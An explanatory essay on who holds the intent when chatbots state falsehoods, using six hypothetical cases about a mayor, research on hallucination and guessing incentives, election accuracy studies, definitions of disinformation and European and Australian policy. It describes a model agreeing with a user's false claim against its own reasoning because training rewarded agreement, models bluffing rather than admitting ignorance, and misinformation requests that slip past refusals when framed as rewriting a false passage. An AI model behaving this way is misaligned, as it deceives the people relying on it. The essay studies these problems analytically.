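# Who holds the intent when a chatbot spreads falsehoods

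## How a chatbot comes to state a falsehood, and who is involved

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it, and disinformation is misinformation that somebody spreads in order to deceive. In a narrower use, misinformation covers only the falsehoods that people spread without meaning to deceive. Fact-checkers, platforms and lawmakers commonly sort falsehoods by this difference in intent. *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (AI Democracy Projects, 2024) describes disinformation as "intended to mislead", and its examples are fake images, videos and voices that "bad actors" made with AI models. In those examples, the people had the intent and used the models as tools. Some philosophers have proposed definitions of disinformation that don't require intent, but the everyday definition does.

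It becomes hard to say who holds the intent behind a falsehood when a chatbot writes it. For example, a chatbot might write "The mayor was convicted of bribery in 2019" about a mayor who has never stood trial. Voters who believe the sentence are equally wrong about the mayor wherever it came from. But a chatbot can produce it in quite different ways, and several parties may have been involved.

The user writes the prompt, the text the chatbot responds to, and receives the answer. The developer is the company that trains the model and sets its general behaviour, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. An operator is a business that puts a model into its own product, as a local newspaper might with a chat box on its website. The operator gives the model standing instructions, called the system prompt, which the user normally does not see. One company can be both developer and operator. OpenAI,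 for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. Outsiders can also influence the answer, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and anybody can publish a web page.

The six mayor cases run as follows.

1. A user asks in good faith what the mayor is known for. The model has no evidence of a conviction and generates one anyway.
2. A user who knows that the mayor is innocent orders a news article about the bribery conviction, gets it and posts it.
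3. A user who has heard the rumour and believes it orders the same article, in the same words, and posts it.
4. The owner of the local newspaper supports the mayor's rival and has put a line in the system prompt telling the chatbot to disparage the mayor. A reader asks an ordinary question about the town hall and gets the sentence.
5. An outsider publishes fake court reports for chatbots to find. A chatbot retrieves one and repeats it to a user who asked honestly.
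6. A user remarks that the mayor was convicted in 2019. The model generates some reasoning before its answer, and the reasoning marks the claim as false. The answer agrees with the user all the same, because training rewarded agreement.

A fact-checker who sees only the sentence will mark it false in every case but cannot tell who, if anyone, intended to deceive. The user who asks for the article knowing it is false is spreading disinformation on the everyday definition, and the user who believes the rumour is not, though their prompts and posts may be identical. With the newspaper's chat box, someone other than the person asking the question wanted the falsehood told. When the model invents the conviction, it is not obvious that anyone wanted it told.

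### How the sentence gets written

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that computes how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is in a given text. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. It learns to do this in pretraining, when the developer runs it on an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers so that the words that actually came next become more probable. Newspapers have printed many sentences about convicted mayors, so "bribery" gets a high probability after "The mayor was convicted of", and the procedure doesn't require checking that particular mayor's court record.

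A false statement that a model generates when nobody asked for a falsehood is usually called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

It is tempting to blame the word-by-word procedure for this. Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, think that this is mostly a distraction, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. Their explanation applies to any model that a developer fits to the overall pattern of a body of text, and it works by turning the task of writing into a yes-or-no test. Divide all plausible sentences on a subject into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Make up a test set, half of it valid sentences from the training text and half errors picked at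 random. Then use the language model as the judge: it passes a sentence if it gives that sentence a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The proof shows that

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged sentences) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with a birthday, which has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies in the text, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. So if a model can't reliably classify statements on some subject as true or false, it will also generate falsehoods about it, even if every sentence in the training text was true.

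Chatbots are most likely to get rare facts wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a freshly pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed.

A small-town mayor's court record is probably more like an obscure person's birthday than like Einstein's, which models seldom get wrong. Newspapers rarely report that a mayor has *not* been convicted of something, so the training text may well not mention it. The comparison is inexact, though. If the user asks only whether the mayor has a conviction, yes or no, there is just one wrong answer, so |V|/|E| is no longer small and this form of the bound guarantees nothing. If the user instead asks what the mayor is known for, there are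 many possible wrong answers, involving different offences and years.

Hallucination is still avoidable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. But it would be a poor model of how people write, and pretraining is meant to produce a good one.

Developers have a second chance to fix the problem in post-training, the stage that turns the raw model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues point to grading as an obstacle. Most of the standard tests developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance, so guessing is always the better strategy under this scoring. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I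 don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but even there "I don't know" might score below an answer containing a hallucination.

The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold in the question and deducting points for mistakes accordingly. With a threshold of t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points, and the 10% guess now has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 × 9, or −8. The argument rests on a proof and a survey of scoring rules. It traces the incentive to guess to rules that people chose, but does not establish how much of any given chatbot's error comes from that incentive. The paper uses the word "bluff" by analogy with students in an exam, but its mathematics does not assume that the model wishes to deceive.

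A chatbot that searches the web can still state a falsehood if its source is wrong. The search system fetches pages and adds their text to the user's question, which should help because the model can then work from a document instead of what it retained from pretraining. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six popular chatbots made more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every county in the United States. One ChatGPT guide included a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The errors often came from websites with wrong information, and many of those websites looked AI-generated. A falsehood can apparently pass from one model to a web page to another model without anyone lying. An outsider can also plant one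 deliberately, and the chatbot's answer may look the same either way.

The Next Web article *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* gives an example similar to the mayor's. A voter asks whether a local candidate has faced criminal charges. Whether the answer is accurate depends on which version of which news report the search happens to find, and one version may be a rewrite that omits the contested clause.

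Finally, a model may state a falsehood because somebody asked it to. The request may be an order for an article, or it may be in a system prompt, which is text placed ahead of the user's question. If a system prompt calls for disparagement, the model may supply some. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, sent that year's ChatGPT each type of request 100 times and counted how many it did not refuse. When the prompt asked outright for "a piece of misinformation", 5% got through, or 9% if the prompt also named a subject and a type of falsehood. All the requests got through when the prompt supplied a false passage to paraphrase or rewrite, or a false sentence to expand into a news story. Requests to introduce errors into a true passage got through 87% of the time, even though they used the word "misinformation".

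Those rates come from a model that is long out of date, but the reason for them probably still applies. A prompt such as "write a news story from this sentence" doesn't indicate whether the sentence is true or whether the user believes it. In the mayor cases, the liar and the believer both send that prompt.

Agreeing with the user, as the chatbot does in the last of the mayor cases, is similar to compliance. In post-training, developers reward the answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. If those answers tend to agree with the user, training strengthens agreement, including agreement with falsehoods. Unlike in the birthday example, the model's own reasoning here already contains the correct answer.

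### How often it happens to people who ask honestly

The 2026 US midterm elections prompted several attempts to count chatbots' errors. The largest to cover voting rules came from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to question seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity, Google's Gemini, and the two AI features in Google Search. The nonprofit's founder, Page Gardner, reported the interim results in October in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions word for word as prompts, so that the questions would match what voters really type. By October they had collected 151,872 answers, covering every candidate in 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governorships.

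In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. 5.9% could have misled a voter into a mistake that matters, such as missing a deadline, turning up on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers had at least one clear factual error.

About a third of Claude's answers on voting failed this test, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each of the seven products supplied the same number of answers, the overall average implies that the other four averaged about 7%. A voter's risk therefore depended a good deal on which chatbot they used, and Gardner says the choice of chatbot mattered more than the question they asked.

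Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers another study, in which the firm Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics and found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. The two studies asked different questions and counted different things as errors, so neither percentage is a general error rate for chatbots, and I would be surprised if one existed.

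Users who ask ordinary questions about voting, as in these tests, far outnumber those who want help spreading falsehoods. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app concerned elections or voting, while requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%, a ratio of roughly 250 to one. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share about elections or voting had passed 5% by Election Day. The count of violations misses liars whose requests looked innocent, so the true ratio is probably lower. Still, most of the election falsehoods that Claude's users encounter probably reach people who wanted the truth.

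### The first attempts to sort model falsehoods by intent

Researchers distinguished early on between hallucinations and falsehoods that users request. In 2023 Chen and Shu proposed a taxonomy of model-generated misinformation with five dimensions, including intent, which they divided into "unintentional generation" and "intentional generation". Their survey *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs* (2023) used the same split. Both categories are defined by the user, though the labels seem to describe the model. Hallucinations that "normal users" receive count as unintentional, and falsehoods that "malicious users" knowingly request count as intentional.

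This was a reasonable simplification for a study of detection. Chen and Shu asked ten people to judge whether news items were factual. The judges caught 40.7% of the false items written by humans, 21.8% of those ChatGPT wrote when asked outright for misinformation, and 9.6% of its hallucinated news. The exact figures don't deserve much weight, because the study used ten judges and a 2023 model, and the items differed in content as well as origin. But the falsehoods that no user had asked for were the hardest to spot, which is a reason not to treat unintentional falsehoods as the milder problem.

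The taxonomy is of limited use for working out who intended a falsehood. It classes requests to paraphrase, rewrite or expand a false passage as "intentional", on the assumption that a malicious user sent them, so a user who sincerely believes the rumour about the mayor is classed with the one who made it up. The reader of the local newspaper is a normal user with an honest question, so judging by the user alone, the sentence in the chat box is unintentional, even though the owner wrote the system prompt to disparage the mayor.

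## Kinds of intent, and what makes a falsehood disinformation

Chen and Shu's two labels, "intentional" and "unintentional", don't fit the newspaper owner in the mayor cases. The owner told the chatbot to disparage the mayor but never asked it to say the mayor had been convicted of bribery. The resulting statement is neither quite what the owner intended nor quite an accident. Criminal lawyers have long graded states of mind like this one.

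### How firmly a person means something

The *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for state criminal statutes in the US, distinguishes four grades of fault and allows for offences that require no fault. Suppose a human editor prints the sentence about the mayor's conviction.

- Purpose: the editor prints it so that voters will believe it. Deceiving them is the editor's "conscious object".
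- Knowledge: the editor prints it to sell newspapers and doesn't care what voters believe, but is practically certain that many will believe it.
- Recklessness: the editor knows that the source has invented stories before, and prints this one without ringing the court. The editor is aware of a serious risk and ignores it.
- Negligence: the editor confuses the mayor with a namesake. The risk never crosses the editor's mind, though a reasonable person would have checked.
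- None: the editor checks the court's own register, which lists the conviction by mistake.

Anybody who meets a higher standard also meets the lower ones, so a law against reckless falsehoods covers deliberate ones too. In the Code, "with intent" means purpose, the highest standard. People use the word more loosely in everyday speech, and many would say that the editor who only wanted to sell newspapers had deceived voters intentionally.

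In the legal sense, a person knows a fact if they are aware that it is highly probable, unless they actually believe the opposite. So a user who thinks the rumour about the mayor is very likely false, and orders the article anyway, knows that it is false. A user who sincerely believes the rumour doesn't have this knowledge, even if the belief is foolish.

Libel law has imposed liability without requiring any of the four grades of intent. The classic example is the House of Lords' *Hulton & Co. v. Jones* (1909). The Sunday Chronicle had printed a piece about a French seaside resort, with disreputable details about an "Artemus Jones" whom the newspaper meant to be fictitious. A real Artemus Jones sued. People who knew him testified that they had taken the piece to be about him, and the jury awarded him £1,750. Lord Loreburn, the Lord Chancellor, said that even a publisher who reasonably believed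 a statement would have no defence if it turned out to be false. The newspaper was probably not blameless, since Jones had once written for it, and Loreburn thought the jury was entitled to suspect some recklessness, but Jones didn't have to prove any to win. Lord Shaw added that words count as meaning what readers would reasonably understand by them, whatever the writer had in mind, a test that a court could apply even to words that no mind composed.

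The US Supreme Court ruled similarly that year in *Elizabeth Peck v. Tribune Company*, holding that a publisher's mistake in printing a woman's portrait "was no excuse". By 1974, in *Gertz v. Robert Welch*, the Court worried that strict liability for publishers might lead to "intolerable self-censorship".

### What the person is after

These grades measure how firmly a person intends an outcome, but they don't specify which outcome. Somebody who publishes a falsehood may want to convince readers that it is true, hurt someone, make money, or simply see it in print.

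People often deceive without wishing to harm anyone. Fallis (2015), in *What Is Disinformation?*, mentions the friend who says "You look great!" out of kindness, and patients who lie to their doctors about their diet because they are embarrassed. Any harm from the patients' lies falls on the patients themselves. People can also cause harm without deceit, as when someone leaks a politician's genuine medical records. Someone who runs a clickbait site may not want to deceive or harm anyone. They want visitors, and a true story that drew as many would do just as well.

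The intent to publish is the weakest of these, and it was the only one the Sunday Chronicle needed to have. With human publishers, it is usually so obvious that nobody disputes it. But when a model invents the mayor's conviction, nobody has even this intent for that particular sentence, although the developer and the operator meant the chatbot to give answers.

The newspaper owner intends harm, and perhaps political profit, but might be happy for the chatbot to use true scandals if there were any. The owner is probably reckless about whether the bribery charge is true. The user who believes the rumour might also be posting the article to ruin the mayor, in which case that user is sincere but still intends harm.

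### Three definitions of disinformation

The most influential definition comes from a 2017 report for the Council of Europe by the media researchers Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan. They sort content by whether it is false and whether somebody means harm by it. Misinformation is false, "but no harm is meant", while disinformation is false and "knowingly shared to cause harm". Their third category, malinformation, is genuine information shared to cause harm, such as leaked medical records.

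Under this definition, disinformation is a falsehood spread by someone who knows it is false and intends harm, and the grid doesn't cover every combination of these conditions. If the user who believes the rumour posts the article to ruin the mayor, the post isn't misinformation, because the user intends harm, but it isn't disinformation either, because the user doesn't know it is false. A clickbait writer who makes up the conviction for advertising money, with no ill will towards anyone, produces misinformation. Everyday usage would call it disinformation, because the writer is deceiving people on purpose.

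Fallis arrives at a different definition by looking for counterexamples to older ones. If disinformation were whatever the source knows to be false, it would include jokes and sarcasm. Equating it with lying would exclude doctored photographs and true but misleading statements. For example, when pursuers who didn't recognise Saint Athanasius asked him where Athanasius was, he truthfully replied "Not far away". The source also doesn't always intend to mislead. Some teachers built a website that advertised a town in Minnesota as a tropical paradise, to train people to spot false information online. They needed the site to be convincing, but didn't want anybody to go on believing it.

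The hardest cases for a definition based on intent involve no awareness of deception. Birds and squirrels sometimes give alarm calls when there is no predator, then eat the food that others leave behind when they flee. These animals probably have no idea that others can hold false beliefs, but they keep making the calls because doing so gets them food. Fallis sees the same pattern in people who sincerely spread conspiracy theories, because websites that promote the theories gain readers who find them convincing.

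On this account, all these cases count as disinformation because the information is misleading and has the function of misleading someone. It can get that function by design, as a chair gets the function of being sat on. It can also get it because the source systematically benefits when people are misled, much as the heart got the function of pumping blood through evolution. An honest mistake doesn't get the function in either way. When the Chicago Tribune printed "Dewey Defeats Truman" in 1948, it misled many readers, but nobody had designed the headline to do so and the newspaper gained nothing from their error. Fallis compares disinformation to a genuine Van Gogh, because whether a painting is genuine depends on its history as well as its appearance, so even a perfect copy isn't one. The articles about the mayor that the liar and the believer order could likewise be identical, even though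 only the liar's is disinformation.

The philosopher Mona Simion dropped function as well as intent in 2023. On Simion's account, which *What's going on*, a later paper in the journal *Episteme*, quotes, content is disinformation in a given context if it has a "disposition to generate or increase ignorance" there. In the version for a particular audience, a message r disinforms that audience about a true proposition p if

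P(p | r) < P(p),

where P is how probable p is on the evidence available to the audience. For example, let p be "the mayor has no conviction", and say that a voter's evidence makes this 97% likely. If the chatbot's sentence brings it down to 60%, the sentence has disinformed the voter, who may still think the mayor is more likely innocent than not.

One of Simion's examples is an AI system that learns to spread false claims about Covid vaccines without its designer intending it and without benefit to anyone. The example involves no intent and no function in Fallis's sense, but Simion thinks a definition of disinformation should include it. The account may then include far too much. If I tell you truthfully that it is raining, and you know that Mary dislikes rain, I have lowered the probability of the true proposition that Mary is out for a walk. Simion accepts that this is disinformation,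 strictly speaking, and argues that calling it that sounds odd only because nobody was discussing Mary. Simion adds that people can disinform others without being to blame for it.

The three definitions give the following verdicts on the mayor cases.

| Case | Knowingly false and meant to harm | Has the function of misleading | Tends to produce ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model invents the conviction | No | Probably not | Yes |
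| 2. Liar orders and posts the article | Yes, if the user means harm | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Believer orders and posts it | No | No, unless somebody systematically gains from the error | Yes |
| 4. Owner's instruction to disparage | Only if the owner knows the charge is false | Probably | Yes |
| 5. Outsider plants fake court reports | Yes, if the outsider means harm | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Answer agrees, against the model's own reasoning | No, unless a model can know and mean harm | Disputable | Usually |

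The function account is the hardest to apply. The usual tests reward guessing, because a right guess scores and a wrong one gets the same zero as "I don't know". So when a model invents the conviction, the falsehood is a by-product of rewarding right guesses. It could still count as disinformation if confident errors kept customers loyal and the developer profited from them. It could also become disinformation later. Fallis thinks that a source who sees people being misled, and could correct them but doesn't, can turn an honest mistake into disinformation. A developer who leaves a reported hallucination in place might be doing that.

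Agreement with the user is closer to the bird's false alarm, because training rewarded the behaviour and nothing in the process needed to understand deception. But the bird eats only if it fools the others, whereas training would also have rewarded the model for agreeing with a user who was right about the mayor. Whether misleading people is part of what training rewards, or only a side effect, depends on how often raters preferred an answer because they didn't notice it was false.

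Simion's account has the opposite problem. It is easy to apply, but nearly every chatbot falsehood counts as disinformation under it, because a falsehood tends to leave readers further from the truth whatever its source. The exceptions depend on the audience. The liar who ordered the article isn't misled by it, though the people who read the post may be. A user who knows that the chatbot agrees with everybody has no reason to treat its agreement as evidence. A fact-checker could use this definition to warn readers, but it doesn't help anyone decide whom to blame.

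Philosophers have not settled on any of the three. *Information hazards as activity and content* (2025) criticises accounts based on harm, on misleading and on ignorance, and offers another based on information hazards. Rambod, Samadi and Eslami (2026) try to combine Fallis's functions with Simion's emphasis on ignorance.

### An argument that no chatbot text is disinformation

If disinformation does require intent, a short argument appears to show that chatbots can't produce any.

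1. A falsehood is disinformation only if its speaker means to deceive.
2. The speaker of a chatbot's text is the model.
3. The model means nothing.

It follows that no chatbot text is disinformation, not even thousands of propaganda articles ordered by a government. The logic is valid, but the conclusion is very hard to accept. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of studies made public up to October 2025, reviews an experiment in which researchers told AI "threat actor" agents to make up plausible statistics. In personalised debates, the agents that used these statistics shifted people's positions significantly more than standard human arguments did. A definition that puts those statistics in the same class as a misprinted birthday isn't much use. So at least one premise must be rejected, though rejecting any of them has drawbacks.

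Denying the first premise means replacing the everyday definition with one like Fallis's or Simion's. Sincere conspiracy theorists may then be spreading disinformation, and so may a chatbot on its own. It would also require a lot of relabelling, since the survey *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) still separates disinformation from misinformation by malicious intent, and a research article from the Parliament of Australia (2026) still uses Wardle and Derakhshan's framework.

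Those who reject the third premise must hold that a model can intend to deceive. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from human psychology, under which a model deceives if it deliberately tries to create a belief that it "itself considers false". This definition assumes that models have something like beliefs and aims, and that these can be detected. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) avoids these assumptions by borrowing a functional definition from animal research, on the grounds that nobody yet knows whether it is useful to attribute intentions to models. *ChatGPT is bullshit* rejects both "lies" and "hallucinations" in favor of "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk that is indifferent to truth.

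Even if models have intentions, a model may not intend to deceive when a user orders propaganda. If it expands a false sentence into a news article, it may have no indication that the sentence is false. It could have beliefs and aims and still be as innocent as a typist. Only the user would have meant to deceive, and under the second premise, the user isn't the speaker.

The second premise looks like the weakest of the three. "Speaker" can mean whoever produces the words or whoever makes the statement, and the argument works only if it means both. If it means the producer of the words, the first premise is false even for human beings. Fallis describes a press secretary who innocently passes on a lie for the boss. The secretary doesn't intend to deceive, but the statement is still disinformation because the boss does. Wardle and Derakhshan also point out that different people may create, produce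 and distribute the same message. If "speaker" instead means whoever makes the statement, the speaker of an article written by a chatbot is presumably the user who ordered and posted it, and the second premise is false.

Denying the second premise also has a drawback, because it requires a rule of attribution, a way to decide whose statement a chatbot's text is. The press secretary is only a partial guide, since the boss knows what the secretary will say. The person who tells an agent to make up statistics intends to deceive without knowing any of the numbers, and the newspaper owner may never read the answer about the conviction. A rule that treated them as the speakers would have to allow that people can make statements they have never seen. That is probably acceptable when they ordered the falsehood, or something much like it. The rule doesn't cover a model that invents a conviction for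 an honest user, because the chatbot isn't passing on anyone's lie. Some courts might attribute that statement to the company, but that wouldn't give the company an intent to deceive.

### Whether any of this is new

A sceptic could reply that intent was always a poor basis for sorting falsehoods. Long before chatbots, people posted rumours under invented names and nobody could tell which of them believed what they wrote. The commentary newsletter The Disinformation Observer gives the example of two people who share the same false story, one knowingly and one in good faith. Both can reach as many people and do as much damage, yet courts, platforms, researchers and governments treat them differently on the basis of "something nobody in the room can see". In practice people either fall back on a default or guess. Farooq and de Vreese (2025) define misinformation to include "harmless or unknown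 intentions", which puts every unproven lie in the milder category. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) instead presents a collection of English texts labelled for malicious intent and tests how well 12 language models can detect it. Such labels can only record what a reader infers from a text about the writer's intent.

The sceptic is right about much of the problem, where chatbots mostly increase the number of falsehoods. The liar and the believer who ask a chatbot for the same article about the mayor are no harder to tell apart than two anonymous posters who share the same link. The outsider who plants fake court reports is doing what forgers have long done.

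Chatbots do weaken the evidence of intent that comes from a writer's style. Researchers on lie detection have looked for traces of deceit there, and Fallis cites a finding that liars are somewhat less likely to use first-person pronouns. When a model writes for both the liar and the believer, the model chooses the pronouns, so they reveal little about either user. But a chatbot can leave records that an anonymous poster doesn't. The liar's earlier prompts may include "he was acquitted, but write it anyway", and the system prompt contains the owner's instruction to disparage the mayor. Anyone with access to those records may be able to prove intent more easily than before, but fact-checkers and readers usually don't have access.

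The new problem with chatbots is that there may be no intent to find. An anonymous poster had some belief about the claim, even if nobody ever learns what it was, and a confession or a seized phone could reveal it. When a model invents the conviction, a complete record of everyone involved might show an honest user, a developer trying to reduce errors and no one who wanted the sentence, so "unknown intent" would be the wrong description. The newspaper's chat box is unusual in another way, because no single person wishes to harm the mayor, composes the false sentence and gives it to a reader. Human organisations also divide up these roles, but someone in them normally has to make up the lie.

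### Hallucination as a category of its own

If nobody intended a hallucination, it may belong in neither of the old categories. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) proposes treating hallucinations as technically and conceptually distinct from human misinformation. Research attributes human misinformation to bias, motivated reasoning or attempts to deceive, whereas a model's errors come from gaps in its training data, an opaque training process and filters that miss subtle mistakes. Shao arranges inaccuracies on a ring by how much human agency they involve. Deliberate deception and flawed prompts are at the bottom. Falsehoods that result from well-meant guardrails involve people less directly, and hallucinations are at the top, where people have the least control.

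Shao gives a practical reason for the proposal, arguing that fact-checks and reminders to think about accuracy often assume a communicator with beliefs or an agenda, which a hallucination lacks. If nobody had a motive for inventing the mayor's conviction, warning a voter about motives would be useless. Explaining that chatbots are unreliable about obscure people would be more helpful.

But Shao adopts a definition of misinformation that covers any content contradicting the best available evidence, whatever its cause, and a hallucinated conviction plainly fits it. Shao is inconsistent on this point, calling hallucinations "a distinct form of misinformation" at the start of the essay and "different from misinformation" at the end. Shao also notes that users help to produce hallucinations when their prompts are vague or contradictory, which blurs the boundary between hallucination and human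 error.

Shao's opening example shows the difficulty. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. People have made the same mistake without a language model. Iran's state-run news agency once reported a poll invented by the Onion, a satirical newspaper, in which most rural white Americans said they would rather have a drink with Mahmoud Ahmadinejad than with Barack Obama. Fallis uses that story to show how satire can mislead people by accident. Both Google and the agency took a joke for news, so it would be strange to put their errors in fundamentally different categories.

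"Hallucination" is probably more useful as the name of a cause, like "misprint" or "mistranslation", than as a third category beside misinformation and disinformation. Engineers need to know the cause to fix it, but readers are still given a false statement, whatever caused it. If the word names only a cause, a hallucination can also become disinformation later, when somebody learns that it is false and keeps spreading it.

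## How fact-checkers and platforms use intent

To show that a hallucination has become disinformation, someone has to find out who learned it was false, and when. Fact-checkers seldom try to do this. They check whether the mayor was convicted, and they can usually settle that from the court's register without any evidence about the person who made the claim.

### Fact-checkers rate the claim

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, certifies fact-checking organisations around the world. Its assessors apply the 31 criteria in *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, none of which mentions intent. Members must hold equivalent claims to the same standard of evidence "regardless of who made the claim". They choose claims mainly by reach and importance, and check every key element against more than one named source, unless only one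 exists. Where possible, they should also contact the person who made the claim to ask for supporting evidence.

Some fact-checkers use the vocabulary of lying without testing whether the speaker meant to deceive. PolitiFact's worst rating, "Pants on Fire", takes its name from a children's rhyme about liars, but its definition requires only that a statement be inaccurate and make a ridiculous claim, so a sincere speaker can receive it.

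Newsrooms have been more careful with the word "lie". In January 2017 the NPR reporter Mary Louise Kelly explained on air that her report had not called Donald Trump's false claims lies because the dictionary definition includes an intent to deceive, and she could not tell what Trump intended. The Washington Post's Fact Checker column waited until August 2018, when it called Trump's denials about hush-money payments a lie after his former lawyer's guilty plea showed what Trump knew. Journalists who follow this practice need evidence of the speaker's intent, as well as evidence that the claim is false, before they call it a lie.

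Fact-checkers therefore have less trouble with the question of a chatbot's intent than one might expect. A false claim that someone was convicted of a crime gets the same rating, for the same reasons, whether a chatbot hallucinated it or a person made it up.

### Official definitions in Europe

Governments and regulators rely more on intent in their definitions. The European Commission's *Online disinformation* defines disinformation as false or misleading content that is spread "with an intention to deceive or secure ..." and may cause public harm. Misinformation is false or misleading content shared without harmful intent.

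The "or" in the first definition has odd results. A clickbait writer who doesn't care what readers believe is spreading disinformation, because the writer wants money. So is the user who believes the rumour about the mayor, if they post it to help the rival win. Read literally, the definition might even cover a newspaper that sells copies containing an honest mistake, or a company that charges for a chatbot that hallucinates. The Commission presumably didn't mean that. Its 2018 action plan, which Defense.info's *The EU Commission's Action Plan Against Disinformation* (2019) summarises, had a similar definition but excluded "inadvertent errors". A hallucination looks like an inadvertent error, at least until somebody reports it to the company.

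These distinctions make little difference to what platforms in Europe have promised to do. The main instrument is the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, published as *The Code*, a set of 43 commitments that platforms, search engines, advertisers, fact-checkers and others sign voluntarily. In the preamble, the signatories agree to use "Disinformation", with a capital D, to cover misinformation, disinformation, influence operations and foreign interference. They promise to limit the spread of harmful false or misleading information, for instance by prohibiting it or ranking it lower, and to show users the verdicts of independent fact-checkers, neither of which requires a platform to determine anyone's intent.

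Intent matters more in the part of the Code about manipulative behaviour. The signatories list fake accounts, bot-driven amplification, impersonation, malicious deepfakes and bought engagement, among other things. Most of these involve deceit, but often about who is speaking or how popular a post is, so a person could do several of them while believing the message.

Since 1 July 2025 the Code has been part of the framework of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Companies can still decline to sign, choose among the commitments or withdraw. But the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) explains that, for the largest platforms, full adherence may count as a suitable way to reduce the systemic risks the Act requires them to manage. Independent auditors check their compliance every year.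 The largest platforms report every six months, and the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation signatories publish their latest reports* covers the reports for the second half of 2025. X, formerly Twitter, is the notable exception among the major platforms, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* (2025).

The Code fits chatbots poorly. Under one commitment, signatories that develop or operate AI systems and spread AI-generated content through their services promise only to "take into consideration" the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act and its list of prohibited manipulative practices. The February 2025 list of signatories includes Google for Search, YouTube and advertising, but not for its Gemini chatbot, and it doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic. The Code may therefore cover an AI answer at the top of a Google search,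 but probably not the same answer in a separate chatbot app.

### Australia's attempt to legislate on suspected intent

Australia came closer to writing intent into law. In September 2024, its government introduced a bill that would have let the media regulator approve and enforce codes of conduct for platforms. Fraser and Murphy (2024), in *Bills Digest No. 14, 2024-25*, explained the bill's definitions to members of parliament. Content was misinformation if it was reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive, was reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm, and fell outside exemptions for satire, professional news and some other purposes. Such content was disinformation if there were also grounds to suspect an intent to deceive, or if the people spreading it used inauthentic behaviour, such as a network of bots that hid who was behind it.

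The bill required only grounds for suspicion, which a platform might have had without access to anyone's private messages. It also applied to more people than the one who posts. HSF Kramer's *Combatting misinformation and disinformation in Australia* (2024) quotes the clause, which covered anyone "disseminating, or causing the dissemination of, the content". That wording would have suited two of the mayor cases well. The newspaper owner and the outsider who plants court reports both cause a falsehood to reach readers without handing it to them. (The owner might have tried to claim the exemption for professional news.)

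But suspected intent alone would have had little effect. As Fraser and Murphy read the bill, a code could require platforms to remove disinformation, or to ban the users behind it, only if inauthentic behaviour was involved. Someone who lied under their real name would have met the definition of disinformation but would not have been subject to either measure.

The intent test also had critics. Some Australian academics wanted to drop the distinction from the bill because misinformation and disinformation may do the same harm, and others pointed out that it is hard to determine why a person posted something. Fraser and Murphy cite reports by the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, according to which the distinction still matters under human rights law despite that difficulty. If a government restricts false speech at all, there is a good case for treating deliberate deceivers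 more harshly than people who are merely wrong.

The House of Representatives passed the bill on 7 November 2024, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024* (2024). The government withdrew it later that month because it lacked the votes in the Senate. VOA's *Australia withdraws misinformation bill after critics compare it to censorship* (2024) quotes the opposition's main complaint that platforms would censor ordinary people to avoid fines.

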